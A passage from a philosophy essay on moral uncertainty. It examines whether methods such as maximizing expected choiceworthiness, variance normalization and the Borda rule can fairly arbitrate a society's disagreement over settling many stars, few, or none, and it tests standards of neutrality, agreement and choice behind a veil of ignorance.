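Even if externalists can answer this, their advice does not help people who disagree about which theory is true. In the example, supporters of growth would take it to mean that they should settle many stars, and everyone else would take it to mean that they should stay. Externalism does weaken the complaint of unfairness, since there may be nothing wrong with giving a false theory less influence than a true one. But a society could act on this only if it knew which theories were false. The true theory might also include a duty to compromise with fellow citizens, though supporters of other theories might reject that duty too.

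### Weaker standards

Defenders of the methods can say that the methods were never meant to be neutral. MacAskill and colleagues ask what a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer, given her credences. A method could identify those preferences perfectly and still favor some theories over others. This is a good reply when one person is deciding for herself, but it does not help anyone who wants to use a method to arbitrate between people with different views.

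They can also point out that refusing to choose a method favours some views. If nobody may leave without a collective decision, deadlock means everyone stays, which is the best outcome on the wildness and unity views. If any group may leave when it likes, deadlock probably means the most eager settlers get their way. The unequal effects of methods are therefore no reason to avoid using one, though this does not help a society decide which to use.

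A less demanding standard is that the case for a method should use no premise about which view is true. This rules out open favouritism, such as settling many stars on the ground that the growth view is correct. But every method in the example can meet the standard, including MEC with the growth scores multiplied by 10, because a claim about what would be at stake if a view were true does not imply that the view is true. All three options therefore remain available.

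A society could instead act only where several methods agree. Of the seven rows in the table of methods, three favour staying, two favour settling a few stars and two favour settling many. If the society also counts MEC normalized by range and by variance over these options, settling a few leads staying by four to three. Adding the Borda rule ties them at four each. Counting methods therefore raises the same difficulty as counting theories. Requiring unanimity avoids the count but produces no decision, which benefits the views that favour the default. Agreement is more useful for ruling options out. For example, all the methods would reject settling many stars in a way that was certain to cause wars, if this was worse than settling a few on every view.

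The most promising standard is that people could accept a rule before knowing whom it will favour. Suppose a member of the society does not know which view she will hold, but knows that the chances are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. If she takes the scores at face value, settling a few stars gives her an expected score of 8, compared with 6 for staying and 4 for settling many. It is also the best choice if she wants to avoid the worst case. But if settling a few scored only 5 on every view, she would stay to maximize her expected score, or settle a few if she were very cautious. Her choice would then depend on her attitude to risk, and she would still need to know how the scores on different views compare.

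She might also reject the exercise, because someone who believes in leaving other worlds alone wants them to remain wild, rather than wanting whichever view she happens to hold to be satisfied. The standard works best for a rule that will govern many decisions and is adopted while people are still unsure which views will gain from it. People choosing a long-run future may no longer be unsure, because they can already work out that MEC with a common unit will usually favour views on which value grows with the number of galaxies.
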